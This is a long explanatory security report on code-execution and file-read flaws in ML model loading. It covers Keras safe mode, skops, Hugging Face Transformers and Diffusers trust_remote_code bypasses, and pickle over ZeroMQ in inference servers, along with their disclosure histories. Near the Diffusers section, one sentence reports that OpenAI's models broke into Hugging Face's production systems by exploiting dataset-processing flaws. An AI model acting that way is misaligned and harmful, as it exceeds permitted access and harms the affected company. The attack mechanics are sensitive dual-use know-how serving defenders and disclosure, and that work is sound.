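These fixes did not cover files in the older `.h5` format. If a user called `load_model` on one with safe mode on, Keras silently ignored the setting. An attacker needed only an ordinary Lambda layer saved in that format.

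The documentation did say that the option applied only to the new format. In the report reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025), the finder accepts that the behaviour was in some sense intentional but calls it misleading. The finder had asked several colleagues, all security researchers, and none expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation.

Google's security team marked the flaw "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and sent the finder to the Keras developers. An email to the address in Keras's security policy got no answer, but a private report on GitHub did. The finder had proposed an error message for the old `.h5` format, but the developers went further and extended safe mode to it in version 3.11.3. Google then assigned the CVE.

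GitHub's advisory lists affected versions from 3.0.0 only, although CERT/CC had described the same gap in Keras 2. A tool that follows this advisory would therefore not alert Keras 2 users, and there were still many of them. Digregorio and colleagues counted 1.1 million downloads of version 2.15.0 and 900,000 of version 2.13.1 in the three weeks after version 3.9.0 came out in March 2025, more than for any Keras 3 release except 3.9.0. These counts include automatic installations, so they overstate the number of people.

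### CVE-2025-49655: a pickle inside the JSON

Keras 3.11.0 included the August fixes but also introduced a new flaw in `TorchModuleWrapper`, a Keras layer that contains a piece of a PyTorch model. The layer stored that piece as a pickle, converted to text so that it could go in `config.json`, and loaded it with PyTorch's weights-only mode explicitly turned off. HiddenLayer's *Unsafe deserialization function leads to code execution when loading a Keras model* (2025) lists versions 3.11.0 to 3.11.2 as affected. A rule that allows only Keras's own saveable classes doesn't block the wrapper, because it is one of them.

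HiddenLayer reported the flaw on 30 July 2025, and the developers published a fix two weeks later. They gave permission for a CVE on 25 August but then did not answer HiddenLayer's proposal to coordinate the announcement. HiddenLayer published on 17 October, 65 days after the fix.

### The CVEs of 2026

Three of the CVEs published for Keras model loading in 2026 can lead to code execution. The others let a file read or write data it should not reach, or use up the computer's memory.

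| CVE | Effect | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-1462 | Runs code when someone uses the model | A layer loads a second model from a path in the file |
| CVE-2026-12481 | Runs code | The Lambda check treats an unset safe mode as "off" |
| CVE-2026-12484 | Runs code | A direct call to `TorchModuleWrapper` unpickles its contents |
| CVE-2026-1669 | Reads local files | The weights file refers to other files on the machine |
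| CVE-2026-12480 | Reads local files | A second type of HDF5 reference escapes the previous fix |
| CVE-2026-12479 | Reaches files outside a temporary folder | A layer's name contains the symbol for a parent folder |
| CVE-2026-0897 | Exhausts memory | A weights file declares an enormous array |
| CVE-2026-12570 | Exhausts memory | The previous fix covered a file editor but not `load_model` |

CVE-2026-1462 involves `TFSMLayer`, a Keras layer that wraps a TensorFlow SavedModel. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026), Keras 3.13.0 loaded the SavedModel without any check, even with safe mode on. TensorFlow's developers describe SavedModel as insecure for untrusted models. The attacker's code runs when the victim makes predictions with the model, so a test that only loads the file would not reveal it.

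OSV's *CVE-2026-12481* (2026) explains that Keras's check for stored code treated an unset safe mode as if it were off. Safe mode can be on, off or unset, and it is unset when a program rebuilds a single layer or copies a model without going through `load_model`. Ordinary loading sets safe mode, so this flaw mainly endangers programs that accept layer descriptions from outside without using `load_model`. OSV lists only version 3.14.0 as affected, whereas another security company, Checkmarx, lists every 3.x release before 3.15.0 in *Deserialization of Untrusted Data*. MITRE's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data in keras-team/keras* (2026) shows that Huntr reserved the CVE number on 17 June, less than two weeks before it stopped taking such reports.

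`TorchModuleWrapper` had the same weakness. HiddenLayer's 2025 advisory first showed a direct call to the wrapper, which it described as non-standard usage, and then a more serious attack through a model file. The fix seems to have addressed only the model-file attack, because CVE-2026-12484 describes the direct call again. The description in Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-12484* (2026) names 3.15.0 as vulnerable, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3634* (2026) lists 3.12.3 and 3.15.0 as fixed.

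### Reading files and exhausting memory

HDF5 lets an array in one file refer to data stored in another. OSV's *CVE-2026-1669* (2026) describes a model whose weights refer to a file on the victim's computer. Keras reads that file and puts its bytes into the model as weights. Safe mode doesn't prevent this because it governs how Keras builds objects, not how it reads weights. The attacker must then see the model's output or get a newly saved copy of the model to learn anything about the file. That is unlikely on a private laptop, but quite possible on a service where strangers upload and run models.

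Keras's fix missed virtual datasets, another HDF5 feature that refers to outside files. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-12480* (2026) lists this second flaw as fixed in 3.12.2 and 3.14.1. GitLab's list includes a third report of the same type, about links between files, for versions up to 3.14.0. A related flaw from 2025, CVE-2025-12058, involved a layer that converts words to numbers, not HDF5. The layer accepts the location of a vocabulary file, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1487* (2026) warns that a model could use this to read a local file or make the victim's machine send a network request, even in safe mode.

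An attacker can trigger the memory flaws with a small file. In GitLab's description of the first flaw, a file of 100 to 400 kilobytes declares an array of 50 million by 50 million numbers. At four bytes each, the array would take 10 petabytes, far more than any computer's memory, and the operating system stops the program. The fix covered `KerasFileEditor`, a tool for inspecting weights, but according to Debian's *CVE-2026-12570*, `load_model` still accepted such files. The cause resembles the false tensor size in PyTorch's CVE-2026-24747, but the Keras records describe only a crash.

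### Pickle's problem in a format that is not pickle

Like the pickled date in the opcode table, a Keras configuration specifies what to import, in its `module` and `class_name` entries, and what arguments to pass, in its settings. The configuration is JSON text, which cannot run on its own, but the loader imports and calls whatever it names. Before version 3.9, an attacker could make the loader call nearly any function on the machine, much as with a pickle.

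Each fix then shortened the list of things a file could name. Version 3.9 permitted whole packages, which was too broad because they included functions, such as the file downloader, written for trusted callers. Version 3.11.0 permitted only saveable objects, but some permitted classes handled their settings unsafely: `TorchModuleWrapper` unpickled them, `TFSMLayer` loaded another model from them, and the vocabulary layer opened any file named in them. To make this approach safe, developers have to review how every permitted class uses the values it receives, and repeat the review whenever they add or change a layer.

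Google's security team told Digregorio and colleagues that "a truly safe_mode in Python for this isn't really possible". That is a fair judgement of a format meant to restore almost any Keras model, including ones with unusual layers, but it is too pessimistic about model formats in general. Digregorio and colleagues point to ONNX, which describes a model using a limited set of mathematical operations and so gives an attacker far fewer operations to misuse. ONNX is less flexible, however. Many scikit-learn models can't be converted to it, and it is better suited to running a finished model than to training it further.

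### How Digregorio and colleagues tested the protections

Several of these flaws came out of one study, in which Digregorio and colleagues compared five frameworks (TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five model-sharing services (Hugging Face, Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub, PyTorch Hub and Keras Hub). They used a 2022 Kaggle survey to pick the most popular ones and read the official documentation to see which offered security features. Among the sharing services, only Hugging Face documented scanning uploads. PyTorch Hub downloads code from a GitHub repository and runs it without any check.

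They then searched by hand for flaws in the source code of Keras's safe mode and the skops format for scikit-learn, the two options that promised security and could also restore a complete model. They found three flaws in each. The six flaws received seven CVEs because Google split one of the Keras findings into CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906. A manual search can't show how many flaws remain, and later reports soon added more in Keras.

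In two of the skops flaws, what skops checked differed from what it used. In CVE-2025-54413, skops checked the type of an object but not which of its attributes the file referenced, so a file could use a harmless object to reach powerful built-in Python functions. In CVE-2025-54412, skops showed the user a name that combined two fields of the file but used only one of them to choose the function. A careful user could approve what looked like part of a scikit-learn model and run something else. The third flaw, CVE-2025-54886, was in a tool that writes documentation for a model. If the file was not a ZIP archive, the tool loaded it with joblib, and therefore with pickle, without warning.

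The skops maintainers worked with the finders on all three skops flaws. They fixed the first two in version 0.12.0 and the third in 0.13.0, where users must explicitly allow pickle. Google's team accepted the early Keras reports, but it responded to the report of the `.h5` flaw by saying it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary. It advised, "Don't rely on safe_mode (maybe a poor name) for that level of protection." The team added that it did not speak for the Keras developers, who fixed the flaw.

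Several weeks after the CVEs became public, Digregorio and colleagues also uploaded their attack files to Hugging Face, with its permission, to test its scanners. Protect AI's scanner recognised the attack from CVE-2025-1550, but JFrog's missed it. The site labelled two malicious skops files "Safe", although none of its scanners supported the format, and labelled Keras models with a harmless Lambda layer "Unsafe". The tests revealed gaps in the scanners but used too few files to estimate an error rate.

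### What users thought the options did

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people about loading shared models. They recruited through social media and by contacting professionals directly, without mentioning that the study was about security. Of the 62 people who completed the survey, the analysis covers only the 53 who had experience of loading or sharing models. Of those, 33 worked mainly in machine learning or AI, 9 in security and 11 in related fields.

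Participants rated how comfortable they would feel running each of four short model-loading scripts, two for Keras and two for PyTorch, on a scale from 1 to 10. The scripts in each pair differed mainly in whether the protective option was on.

| | Average comfort, option off | Average comfort, option on | Worried about code execution, off | Worried about code execution, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
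| Keras, `safe_mode` | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

Eight participants still worried about Keras with safe mode on. Four of them were security specialists, and the other four were among the 44 participants who were not (9%). Thirty-nine participants said a sharing site with built-in scanners, such as Hugging Face, would make them more comfortable.

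A statistical test compared each person's two ratings. Chance alone would produce a shift as consistent as the one for Keras with a probability of about 3 in a billion, and the one for PyTorch with a probability of 0.5%. The option therefore almost certainly affected how these participants answered. They were not a random sample, so the test can't show whether they resemble other users. Even in a random sample, the 15% who remained worried about Keras would be compatible with a true figure from about 8% to 27%. Digregorio and colleagues call the results indicative, not representative.

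The survey measured how comfortable people said they were, not what they do with a real file from a stranger. Some extra comfort was justified because safe mode does block ordinary Lambda attacks in `.keras` files, but it was a mistake to stop worrying about code execution altogether. The survey also cannot establish that the word "safe" caused the difference between Keras and PyTorch. For the PyTorch script with weights-only mode on, participants also learned that they would have to get the model's code separately, which gave them another reason to be cautious. A better test of the name would show the same Keras script to two randomly chosen groups, with the option called `safe_mode` for one and a neutral name such as `block_lambda` for the other.

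## Hugging Face Transformers and Diffusers: code run through configuration files

Hugging Face publishes two Python libraries, Transformers and Diffusers, that download models from its website and run them. Transformers is mainly for language models, and Diffusers is for models that generate images, video and audio. In both libraries, the `from_pretrained` function takes the name of a repository, fetches its files and returns a working model. The function reads a configuration file to decide which code to use, as Keras does. Six CVEs published between May and September 2026 concern the consent setting for this step. Five describe ways a repository can run its own code on the user's machine without permission, and the sixth describes a way to write code to the disk.

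### What trust_remote_code promises

The `trust_remote_code` option controls whether `from_pretrained` may run Python files that come with a model. When it is False, the default, the library should use only its own code. If a model can't load without the repository's code, the user gets an error. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) reproduces the Diffusers error message, which includes the name of the Python file, a link to a page where the user can read it, and a request to set the option to True.

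Setting the option to True gives the repository's code the same permissions as the user's own programs. Unlike PyTorch's weights-only mode, the option has no list of permitted functions, so the user has to read the code or trust its author. The option covers only Python code from repositories. If the weights are in a pickle file, setting it to False doesn't protect the user from them, and protection depends on how the library calls `torch.load`.

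Many companies nevertheless treat loading as safe when the option is off and unsafe when it is on. Pluto Security, which found CVE-2026-4372, reports in *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* that security guides recommend leaving it off and that automated tools search source code for places that turn it on. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) quotes Yotam Perkal, a research director at Pluto Security, as saying that organisations had spent years building policies on this assumption. Such policies work only if the library always checks the option before running a repository's code.

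### CVE-2026-4372: a repository name in the configuration

The flaw in Transformers came from three design choices, none of which would have run an attacker's code on its own. One was how the library read `config.json`, the file that holds a model's settings, such as vocabulary size. Transformers set a few well-known values itself, then copied every other entry onto an internal configuration object, whatever the entry's name. Python programmers start a name with an underscore to mark it as internal, but Python doesn't stop other code from changing it. A downloaded file could therefore set fields meant only for the library's own use.

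The library also kept the name of the attention implementation in one of these internal fields, `_attn_implementation_internal`. Attention is the calculation that relates each piece of a text to the others. The library offers several implementations that differ in speed and memory use, and most users never choose between them.

The last option was to let the library download other implementations. In March 2025, Transformers 4.50.0 introduced Hub Kernels, fast versions of such calculations that developers publish as Python packages on Hugging Face's website. If the field contained a value of the form `owner/repository`, Transformers treated the value as a kernel repository, then downloaded and imported the package without asking the user or checking a signature. Importing a package runs its code, so the import alone was enough for an attack.

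An attacker needed two repositories, one holding the harmful package and the other holding an ordinary-looking model whose `config.json` named the first repository in the internal field. Loading the model with default settings ran the package before `from_pretrained` had finished. The model's repository could contain only safetensors weights and JSON, so scanning it for dangerous pickles or Python files would have found none. Searching the victim's source code for `trust_remote_code=True` would also have found nothing.

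Transformers removed the internal field when it saved a configuration, but an attacker could write the JSON by hand and include it. When Transformers loaded a configuration, it replaced a related public field, `attn_implementation`, with the value the user had requested, but it left the internal field in place.

The copying of fields was much older than Hub Kernels, and the two existed together for five months without this flaw. According to Pluto Security, the dangerous connection between them appeared in version 4.56.0, when developers reorganised the code that loads kernels. They called the change "Clean-up kernel loading and dispatch", and a reviewer may have had no reason to think about how the library reads model files.

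### The kernels package and the fix

The attack worked only if the victim had installed `kernels`, the optional package that does the downloading, either directly or through the Transformers extras named `kernels` or `all`. Pluto Security argues that this requirement concentrated the risk without reducing it, because the package is most common on machines with graphics cards, and those machines often hold cloud credentials and private data. But the company also counted about 1.7 million downloads of `kernels` while the flaw existed, compared with 232 million downloads of the vulnerable Transformers versions, so most installations probably lacked the package. The comparison is rough because one download can end up in a container image that runs on many machines.

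Hugging Face fixed the flaw in Transformers 5.3.0 with two changes. The library no longer copies two internal fields from `config.json`, one for attention and a similar one for another part of some models. The kernel loader now requires `trust_remote_code=True` for kernels from outside `kernels-community`, Hugging Face's official organisation for kernels on its website.

Pluto Security criticised the first change because it blocks particular field names, so developers have to foresee every dangerous field, including any they add later. The company would prefer a list of permitted fields, but that would take more work in a library where each architecture has its own settings. The second change gives stronger protection because it applies however a repository's name reaches the kernel loader.

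Official kernels still load without the user's consent, so users have to trust everyone who can publish in that organisation. Hugging Face's *Security* page for kernel developers warns that their code might run on "thousands or even millions of machines".

### Nine days to a fix, then 81 to a CVE

The finders' account and MITRE's CVE record, *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), together give an unusually complete history of one disclosure.

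| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 August 2025 | Developers add the vulnerable code and release it the same day in version 4.56.0 |
| 23 February 2026 | Pluto Security reports the flaw to Huntr |
| Late February | Huntr's bot closes the report as a duplicate, and Pluto Security files a private report on GitHub |
| 2 March | A Hugging Face maintainer publicly proposes a change titled "Fix kernels security issue" |
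| 3 March | Hugging Face accepts the change, and Pluto Security also emails its security team |
| 4 March | Hugging Face releases version 5.3.0 with the fix |
| 6 March | Hugging Face confirms the fix and arranges for Huntr to reopen the report |
| 18 March | Huntr reserves the CVE number |
| 22 May | Huntr gives Hugging Face 48 hours' notice of publication |
| 24 May | Huntr publishes the CVE |
| 4 June | Pluto Security announces its findings |

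The bot wrongly matched the report to one from February 2024. The older report can't have described this flaw, because Transformers didn't have Hub Kernels until 13 months later. Huntr also automatically lowered the finders' credibility rating. If Pluto Security had accepted the bot's decision, Hugging Face might not have learned of the flaw until someone else found it.

A maintainer warned that the GitHub report might not have notified the right people, so Pluto Security also wrote to Hugging Face's security address. By then the maintainer had proposed the fix, and users could install it nine days after the original report.

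The details were published on 24 May, exactly 90 days after Pluto Security's report to Huntr, although a fix had existed for most of that time. Huntr may simply have waited for the usual disclosure period to end. Under the OpenSSF policy, the details would have become public sooner.

Many users still got no alert on 24 May. GitHub copied the record two days later as *GHSA-29PF-2H5F-8G72* (2026), but the copy was at first unreviewed and listed no affected package, so Dependabot could not send alerts. Hugging Face could have avoided this by publishing Pluto Security's private GitHub report as an advisory that listed the package name and affected versions.

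### The case for and against a silent fix

For 81 days, the fix in 5.3.0 was close to a silent fix like PyTorch's for CVE-2025-32434, except that Hugging Face mentioned it in the release notes. Under the heading "Kernels", Hugging Face reported fixes for "several kernel-related issues including a security vulnerability", next to ordinary fixes to other features. It also listed the title of the change, but gave no severity, CVE number or affected versions, and did not mention that the flaw bypassed `trust_remote_code`.

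As with PyTorch, the main reason to delay an advisory is to give people time to upgrade before attackers read the details. This matters more when the finders' write-up includes working attack code, as it does here.

Public source code weakens that argument here too. Anyone watching the Transformers repository could see a change with "security" in its title two days before the release. The change included a list of forbidden fields, which showed attackers which field to set. The delay therefore mainly kept the information from the people who needed to upgrade.

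Routine upgrades are also slower when the fix requires a new major version. The CVE record lists 5.3.0 as the only fix, and a team on version 4.57 may have had to change its own code before moving to version 5. Few teams would upgrade quickly after reading half a sentence about kernels, but many have a process for urgent security updates.

A maintainer can also publish some facts about a vulnerability first and the rest later. On 4 March, Hugging Face could have issued a short advisory with the severity, the affected versions and the `kernels` condition, and left the technical description for later. Pluto Security published its write-up 11 days after the CVE, so the technical details don't have to come out with the first notice.

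Nobody has reported an attack that used this flaw. CISA, which adds notes to CVE records, listed no known exploitation on 26 May. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no attack happened, because an attack would produce no warning or unusual log entry, and few people knew which field to search for. Pluto Security advises users to look for `_attn_implementation_internal` in any `config.json` they have downloaded.

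Pluto Security cites a malicious repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, that reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list and recorded about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. Some of those downloads may have been automatic or faked, so the number of victims is unclear. Victims had to run a script themselves before it stole their passwords and keys, whereas an attack using CVE-2026-4372 would only have required them to load the model.

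### A lower score and a wider range of versions

Pluto Security scored the flaw at 9.6 (critical). Hugging Face lowered the score to 7.8 (high), although the CVE record's description still calls the flaw critical. The published CVSS string describes a local attack that requires user action and stays within one system.

The researchers who found the flaw don't give their own CVSS vector string. One combination that produces 9.6 is a network attack that requires user action and damages a separately protected system. Damage to a separate system is hard to justify here, because the attacker's code runs with the permissions of the program that loaded the model. Without it, the score would be 8.8. The rest of the reduction comes from changing the attack vector from "network" to "local".

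CVSS allows the attack vector "local" when the attacker relies on a person to open a malicious file. That fits a model received by email better than a call to `from_pretrained`, which downloads both the configuration and the harmful package from the internet. GitHub chose "network" for CVE-2026-44827, a Diffusers flaw that also begins with an ordinary call to `from_pretrained`, and scored it 8.8.

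The CVE record lists every release before 5.3.0 as vulnerable, while Pluto Security, which found the flaw, lists only 4.56.0 to 5.2.x because earlier releases lack the code that connects the internal field to the kernel loader. Pluto Security's range is more convincing because it traced the change that introduced the flaw. A scanner that follows the CVE record will raise a false alarm about version 4.55, which users can clear only by upgrading to 5.3.0 or later.

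The `kernels` package does not appear in the CVE record, so an administrator who reads only the record cannot tell that machines without the package were safe, or that uninstalling it would have been a quick workaround.

### CVE-2026-5241: a file that granted its own permission

Another flaw in Transformers became public on 3 June 2026. It affected LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. LightGlue uses a second model to find those points, so its configuration refers to another one that Transformers also has to load.

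According to GCVE's *Policy Bypass in LightGlue Nested Config Resolution in huggingface/transformers* (2026), the LightGlue code read `trust_remote_code` for the inner model from the downloaded `config.json`. If a user set the option to False and the file set it to True, Transformers applied the user's setting to the outer model but the file's setting to the inner one, and ran Python code supplied by the attacker.

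In CVE-2026-4372, code ran through a path that had no consent check. LightGlue's loader did check for consent, but accepted it from the attacker's file. A reviewer could easily miss this because the inner call passed a value for `trust_remote_code` and so appeared to respect the setting.

The description names version 5.2.0, but the list of affected versions includes everything before 5.5.0. If the list is right, people who upgraded to 5.3.0 because of CVE-2026-4372 were still exposed to this flaw. In the same record, Red Hat lists more than twenty OpenShift AI container images that had to be rebuilt, because each has its own copy of the library.

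### What the user consents to

A disagreement in September 2026 led Hugging Face to state more precisely what `trust_remote_code` covers. Some repositories include a Python file that changes how a model generates text. Transformers versions 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 copied this file to the user's disk before checking for consent. If the user refused, the file did not run, but it stayed on the disk. CERT/CC published this as CVE-2026-80047, and Hugging Face fixed it in version 5.17.0.

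CERT/CC said this broke the rule followed elsewhere in Transformers that the library asks before downloading any code. It also warned that the library might later run the stored file while loading a model the user did trust. Hugging Face confirmed that the library had wrongly downloaded the code before asking, but replied that consent "still governed execution". It also rejected the warning about later loads. The path of each stored file includes a 40-character code identifying the exact version of the repository it came from, so a file from one repository can't take the place of a file from another.

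Hugging Face asked for a demonstration of such an attack. Unless someone provides one, Hugging Face has the stronger case, and the flaw only leaves an unwanted file. CISA had scored the flaw at 7.8, assuming that an attacker could take full control of the user's data. Hugging Face's score of 4.3 better fits a file that does not run. Hugging Face based its score on an attacker working over the network. The same assumption would have raised the score for CVE-2026-4372 from 7.8 to 8.8.

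Users who set the option to True face a different problem, because the code may change after they read it. Zaban and Shani found that some loading routes in Transformers look up the newest version of a repository twice, once for the configuration and again for the Python code. An author with a good reputation could briefly replace harmless code with a malicious version, which would run for anyone who loaded the model during that time. Transformers prints a warning that it has downloaded a new file, but runs the file anyway. Requesting one exact revision of the code prevents this and is the only way for users to be sure that they run what they reviewed.

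### Diffusers: a check in one step, loading in another

Many models in Diffusers have several parts. An image generator may include a tokenizer, a network that processes the image in compressed form, and a decoder that turns the result into pixels. An object called a pipeline runs these parts together, and the file `model_index.json` lists the classes it needs. Some repositories include their own Python code for the pipeline or one of its parts.

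Before version 0.38.0, `from_pretrained` worked in two steps. It first called `download`, which fetched the files, checked for custom code and stopped if the user had not allowed it. Then `from_pretrained` reread the configuration from disk, determined which code it needed and imported it. The second step did not check for consent, so an attacker could bypass `trust_remote_code` with any custom code that `download` failed to detect but the second step found.

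| CVE | What `download` missed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | A file with a special name | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-45804 | A change made to the repository after the check | 7.5 |
| CVE-2026-44513 | Code in a second repository or in a folder on the user's disk | 8.8 |

CVE-2026-44827 came from a mistake in handling file names. Users can request a custom pipeline by name, and Diffusers adds `.py` to find the file. If the user gives no name, the value is `None`. The check in `download` correctly treated this as "no custom pipeline", but the second step still added `.py`, looked for a file called `None.py`, and imported it if the repository had one. The user didn't have to set any option, and the configuration could look normal. Diffusers also downloaded the file automatically, according to MITRE's *Diffusers* (2026).

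CVE-2026-45804 was in `download`, where Diffusers requested the configuration file, checked it, and then requested the rest of the repository, including the configuration again. Unless the user had specified a revision, each request fetched the newest version. If an attacker added malicious code between the two requests, Diffusers checked the harmless version and then imported the malicious one. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Zaban and Shani apply the term to all the Diffusers flaws, but only this one requires the attacker to change anything between the check and the loading.

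The gap lasted about 0.3 seconds according to Zaban and Shani's article and about 0.5 seconds according to the advisory, which Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-42205 · Pypi · Diffusers* (2026) reproduces. An attacker could not target a particular person, but could catch a few users of a popular model by changing it repeatedly. If one person a second started to download the model, each change would catch 0.3 to 0.5 people on average, and ten changes would catch three to five. People who started their download just after a change would get the usual error message about custom code, which might expose the attack. The attacker would also need control of a popular repository, and the flaw did not affect anyone who already had the files or had requested an exact revision.

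GitHub's *Diffusers has a `trust_remote_code` bypass via `custom_pipeline` and local custom components* (2026) describes three variants of CVE-2026-44513. In one, the user loads a model from one repository and names a second repository as the source of a custom pipeline. Diffusers checked only the first repository's file list for custom code, found none, and imported the pipeline from the second. The user has at least asked for someone else's code in this case, so the missing check matters less than it did for `None.py`.

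The other two variants involve a model already in a folder on the user's disk. `from_pretrained` never called `download` in these cases, so no check took place. In one, the user again names an outside pipeline, but in the other they only open a folder that contains custom code for part of the model. The second is more serious because someone might well download a repository to inspect it, then load it from disk believing that Diffusers would still require their approval before running any code.

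Version 0.38.0 moved the check to the function that loads each Python file of this type, whether from a website or a local folder. This is a better design than adding more conditions to `download`, because any new loading code that uses this function gets the check too.

### One fix for private and public reports

Zaban and Shani, of the security company Zafran, privately reported `None.py` and the timing flaw to Hugging Face on 19 March 2026. Their timeline shows no reply until after the fixed version came out. The GitHub user Vancir described the three variants of CVE-2026-44513 in a public issue, which was opened between 10 and 12 April, based on its number.

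On 12 April, a contributor publicly proposed a change called "Improve `trust_remote_code`". Its description cited Vancir's issue and explained how to get past the check, according to a Hugging Face list of proposed changes. The change closed the flaws that Zafran had reported privately more than three weeks earlier. The public issue appears to have prompted the fix, though the private report may have influenced the developers.

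| CVE | Reported in 2026 | Fix released | CVE published | Days from fix to CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 (Transformers) | 23 February, privately | 4 March | 24 May | 81 |
| CVE-2026-44827 | 19 March, privately | 30 April | 14 May | 14 |
| CVE-2026-45804 | 19 March, privately | 30 April | 15 July | 76 |
| CVE-2026-44513 | 10–12 April, publicly | 30 April | 14 May | 14 |

The public report led to a fix in less than three weeks, while the private reports took six. But attackers could read about the bypass for at least 18 days before users could install a fixed version. Zafran's private report did not create that risk, and the flaw it described was more dangerous because `None.py` worked against users who had never heard of custom pipelines.

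Diffusers users got an advisory much sooner than Transformers users had. GitHub published the first one, for `None.py`, at 02:24 UTC on 7 May, a week after the release. It was marked as withdrawn three hours later. Six minutes after that, the advisory for Vancir's variants appeared under the same title. The two reports shared a fix, so someone may have taken them for duplicates.

According to GitHub's withdrawn advisory, `None.py` should have its own CVE because it has a different cause and needs no unusual settings. A separate CVE is also useful in practice, because the advisory for CVE-2026-44513 describes that flaw as affecting people who use custom pipelines, so someone who never uses them could have ignored it and stayed exposed to `None.py`. GitHub reserved a separate number on the evening of 7 May and published both CVEs a week later. Lutra Security's *Diffusers* (2026) also lists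 the dates for CVE-2026-44513. GCVE's copy of the `None.py` advisory still carries the withdrawal date, so tools that skip withdrawn advisories may not show it.

Zaban and Shani date the publication of CVE-2026-45804 to 20 May, but that is the date of the GitHub advisory. The official record, MITRE's *Diffusers* (2026), appeared eight weeks later. The delay probably did little harm, because anyone who had responded to the other two CVEs already had the fix. Debian's *CVE-2026-44827* has the label "NOT-FOR-US", which Debian uses for software it does not package, so Debian users should not expect a notice from their distribution about any of these vulnerabilities.

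Zafran published its findings on 27 July. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported them alongside a recent break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had entered Hugging Face's production systems by exploiting flaws in how the company processed datasets, not the model-loading flaws in Diffusers.

### Another bypass, and two styles of release note

Diffusers' loading code has changed again since version 0.38.0. According to *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) on Releasebot, a site that copies developers' announcements, version 0.41.0 came out on 6 October and looks up a repository's newest revision only once, at the start of `from_pretrained`. All later requests can then use the same revision, which removes the gap behind CVE-2026-45804. The earlier fix only made Diffusers require consent before importing code added during the gap.

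On 27 October, version 0.42.1 fixed another way to bypass `trust_remote_code`. A Diffusers configuration gives a library name and a class name for each part of a model, and the new version changes how Diffusers uses the library name to import code. The previous fix had put the consent check in the function that loads Python files from repositories, but this evidently did not cover every way a configuration could select code.

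Hugging Face announced this fix far more clearly than the one in Transformers 5.3.0. It mentioned the `trust_remote_code` bypass in the title of the release notes and opened the text by calling this a security release. It also linked to an advisory and encouraged everyone on version 0.42.0 to upgrade. Readers can tell from the notes that the update matters, even if they received no alert.

The Transformers developers were still giving much less detail in November. Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026) reproduces their notes for version 5.22.2, described as a patch for security and distributed computing. The only security entry is "Harden our Jinja sandboxing". Transformers uses Jinja, a language for text templates, to format conversations for a model, and the sandbox limits what a template from a repository can do. The notes don't explain whether a malicious template could have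 escaped the sandbox or which versions were affected. The change may have been a precaution rather than a fix for a known flaw, but users can't tell from the notes how soon they need to upgrade.

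## Inference servers: pickle received over the network

An inference server is a program that keeps a trained model in memory and answers requests from many users. Several use pickle for messages between their own processes, so an attacker who can reach the right network port can send a malicious pickle directly, without waiting for someone to load a malicious model.

### Why servers send each other Python objects

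A large language model may not fit on one graphics card, so servers often split it across several cards, sometimes in different machines. Some servers also divide the work by stage, with one group of machines processing the prompt and another generating the answer. The two groups have to share the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for text the model has already processed. Even on a single computer, a server usually runs as several processes that can't read each other's memory.

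To send a Python object to another process, a program first turns it into bytes, often with pickle. Many servers then send the bytes through ZeroMQ, a messaging library that does not check who sent a message unless a developer sets this up. Its Python version includes `recv_pyobj`, a function that receives a message and immediately unpickles it but, like `numpy.load`, doesn't have "pickle" in its name.

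The address where the server listens mainly determines who can send such a message. If it listens on localhost, it accepts connections only from the same machine. If it listens on all network interfaces, any computer that can reach the machine can connect. A server that spreads its work over several machines must listen on an address the others can reach. Developers often assume that only their own processes will use the port, as PyTorch's developers do for distributed computing.

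### ShadowMQ: the same code in several projects

In 2024 the security company Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack, a framework for building applications with Llama models, used `recv_pyobj` on a ZeroMQ socket that required no login. Meta fixed the vulnerability, CVE-2024-50050, for which The Hacker News (2025) lists two severity scores, 6.3 and 9.3. Oligo then searched other inference servers, found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve, and named the pattern ShadowMQ.

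Some of the vulnerable code was copied between projects. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular took code from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo documents copying only between these three projects, although The Hacker News calls Meta's flaw the root cause of the others. Oligo found Meta's flaw first, but Meta may not have written the code first. Developers can also make the same mistake independently by choosing the same convenient function.

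| Project | CVE | Response, as Oligo reported it in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added an HMAC check to messages |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack |
| SGLang | None at the time | Incomplete fixes |
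| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | No fix |

JSON and msgpack describe data such as numbers, text and lists, and have no instruction for calling a function, so Meta and Modular removed the cause of the vulnerability by switching to them. NVIDIA's HMAC check blocks messages from senders without the secret key, but an attacker who breaks into one machine that holds the key can still send harmful pickles to the rest. The check also didn't protect every part of the product. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-24220* describes a later flaw in TensorRT-LLM's image-generation server, which again deserialized ZeroMQ messages without authorisation.

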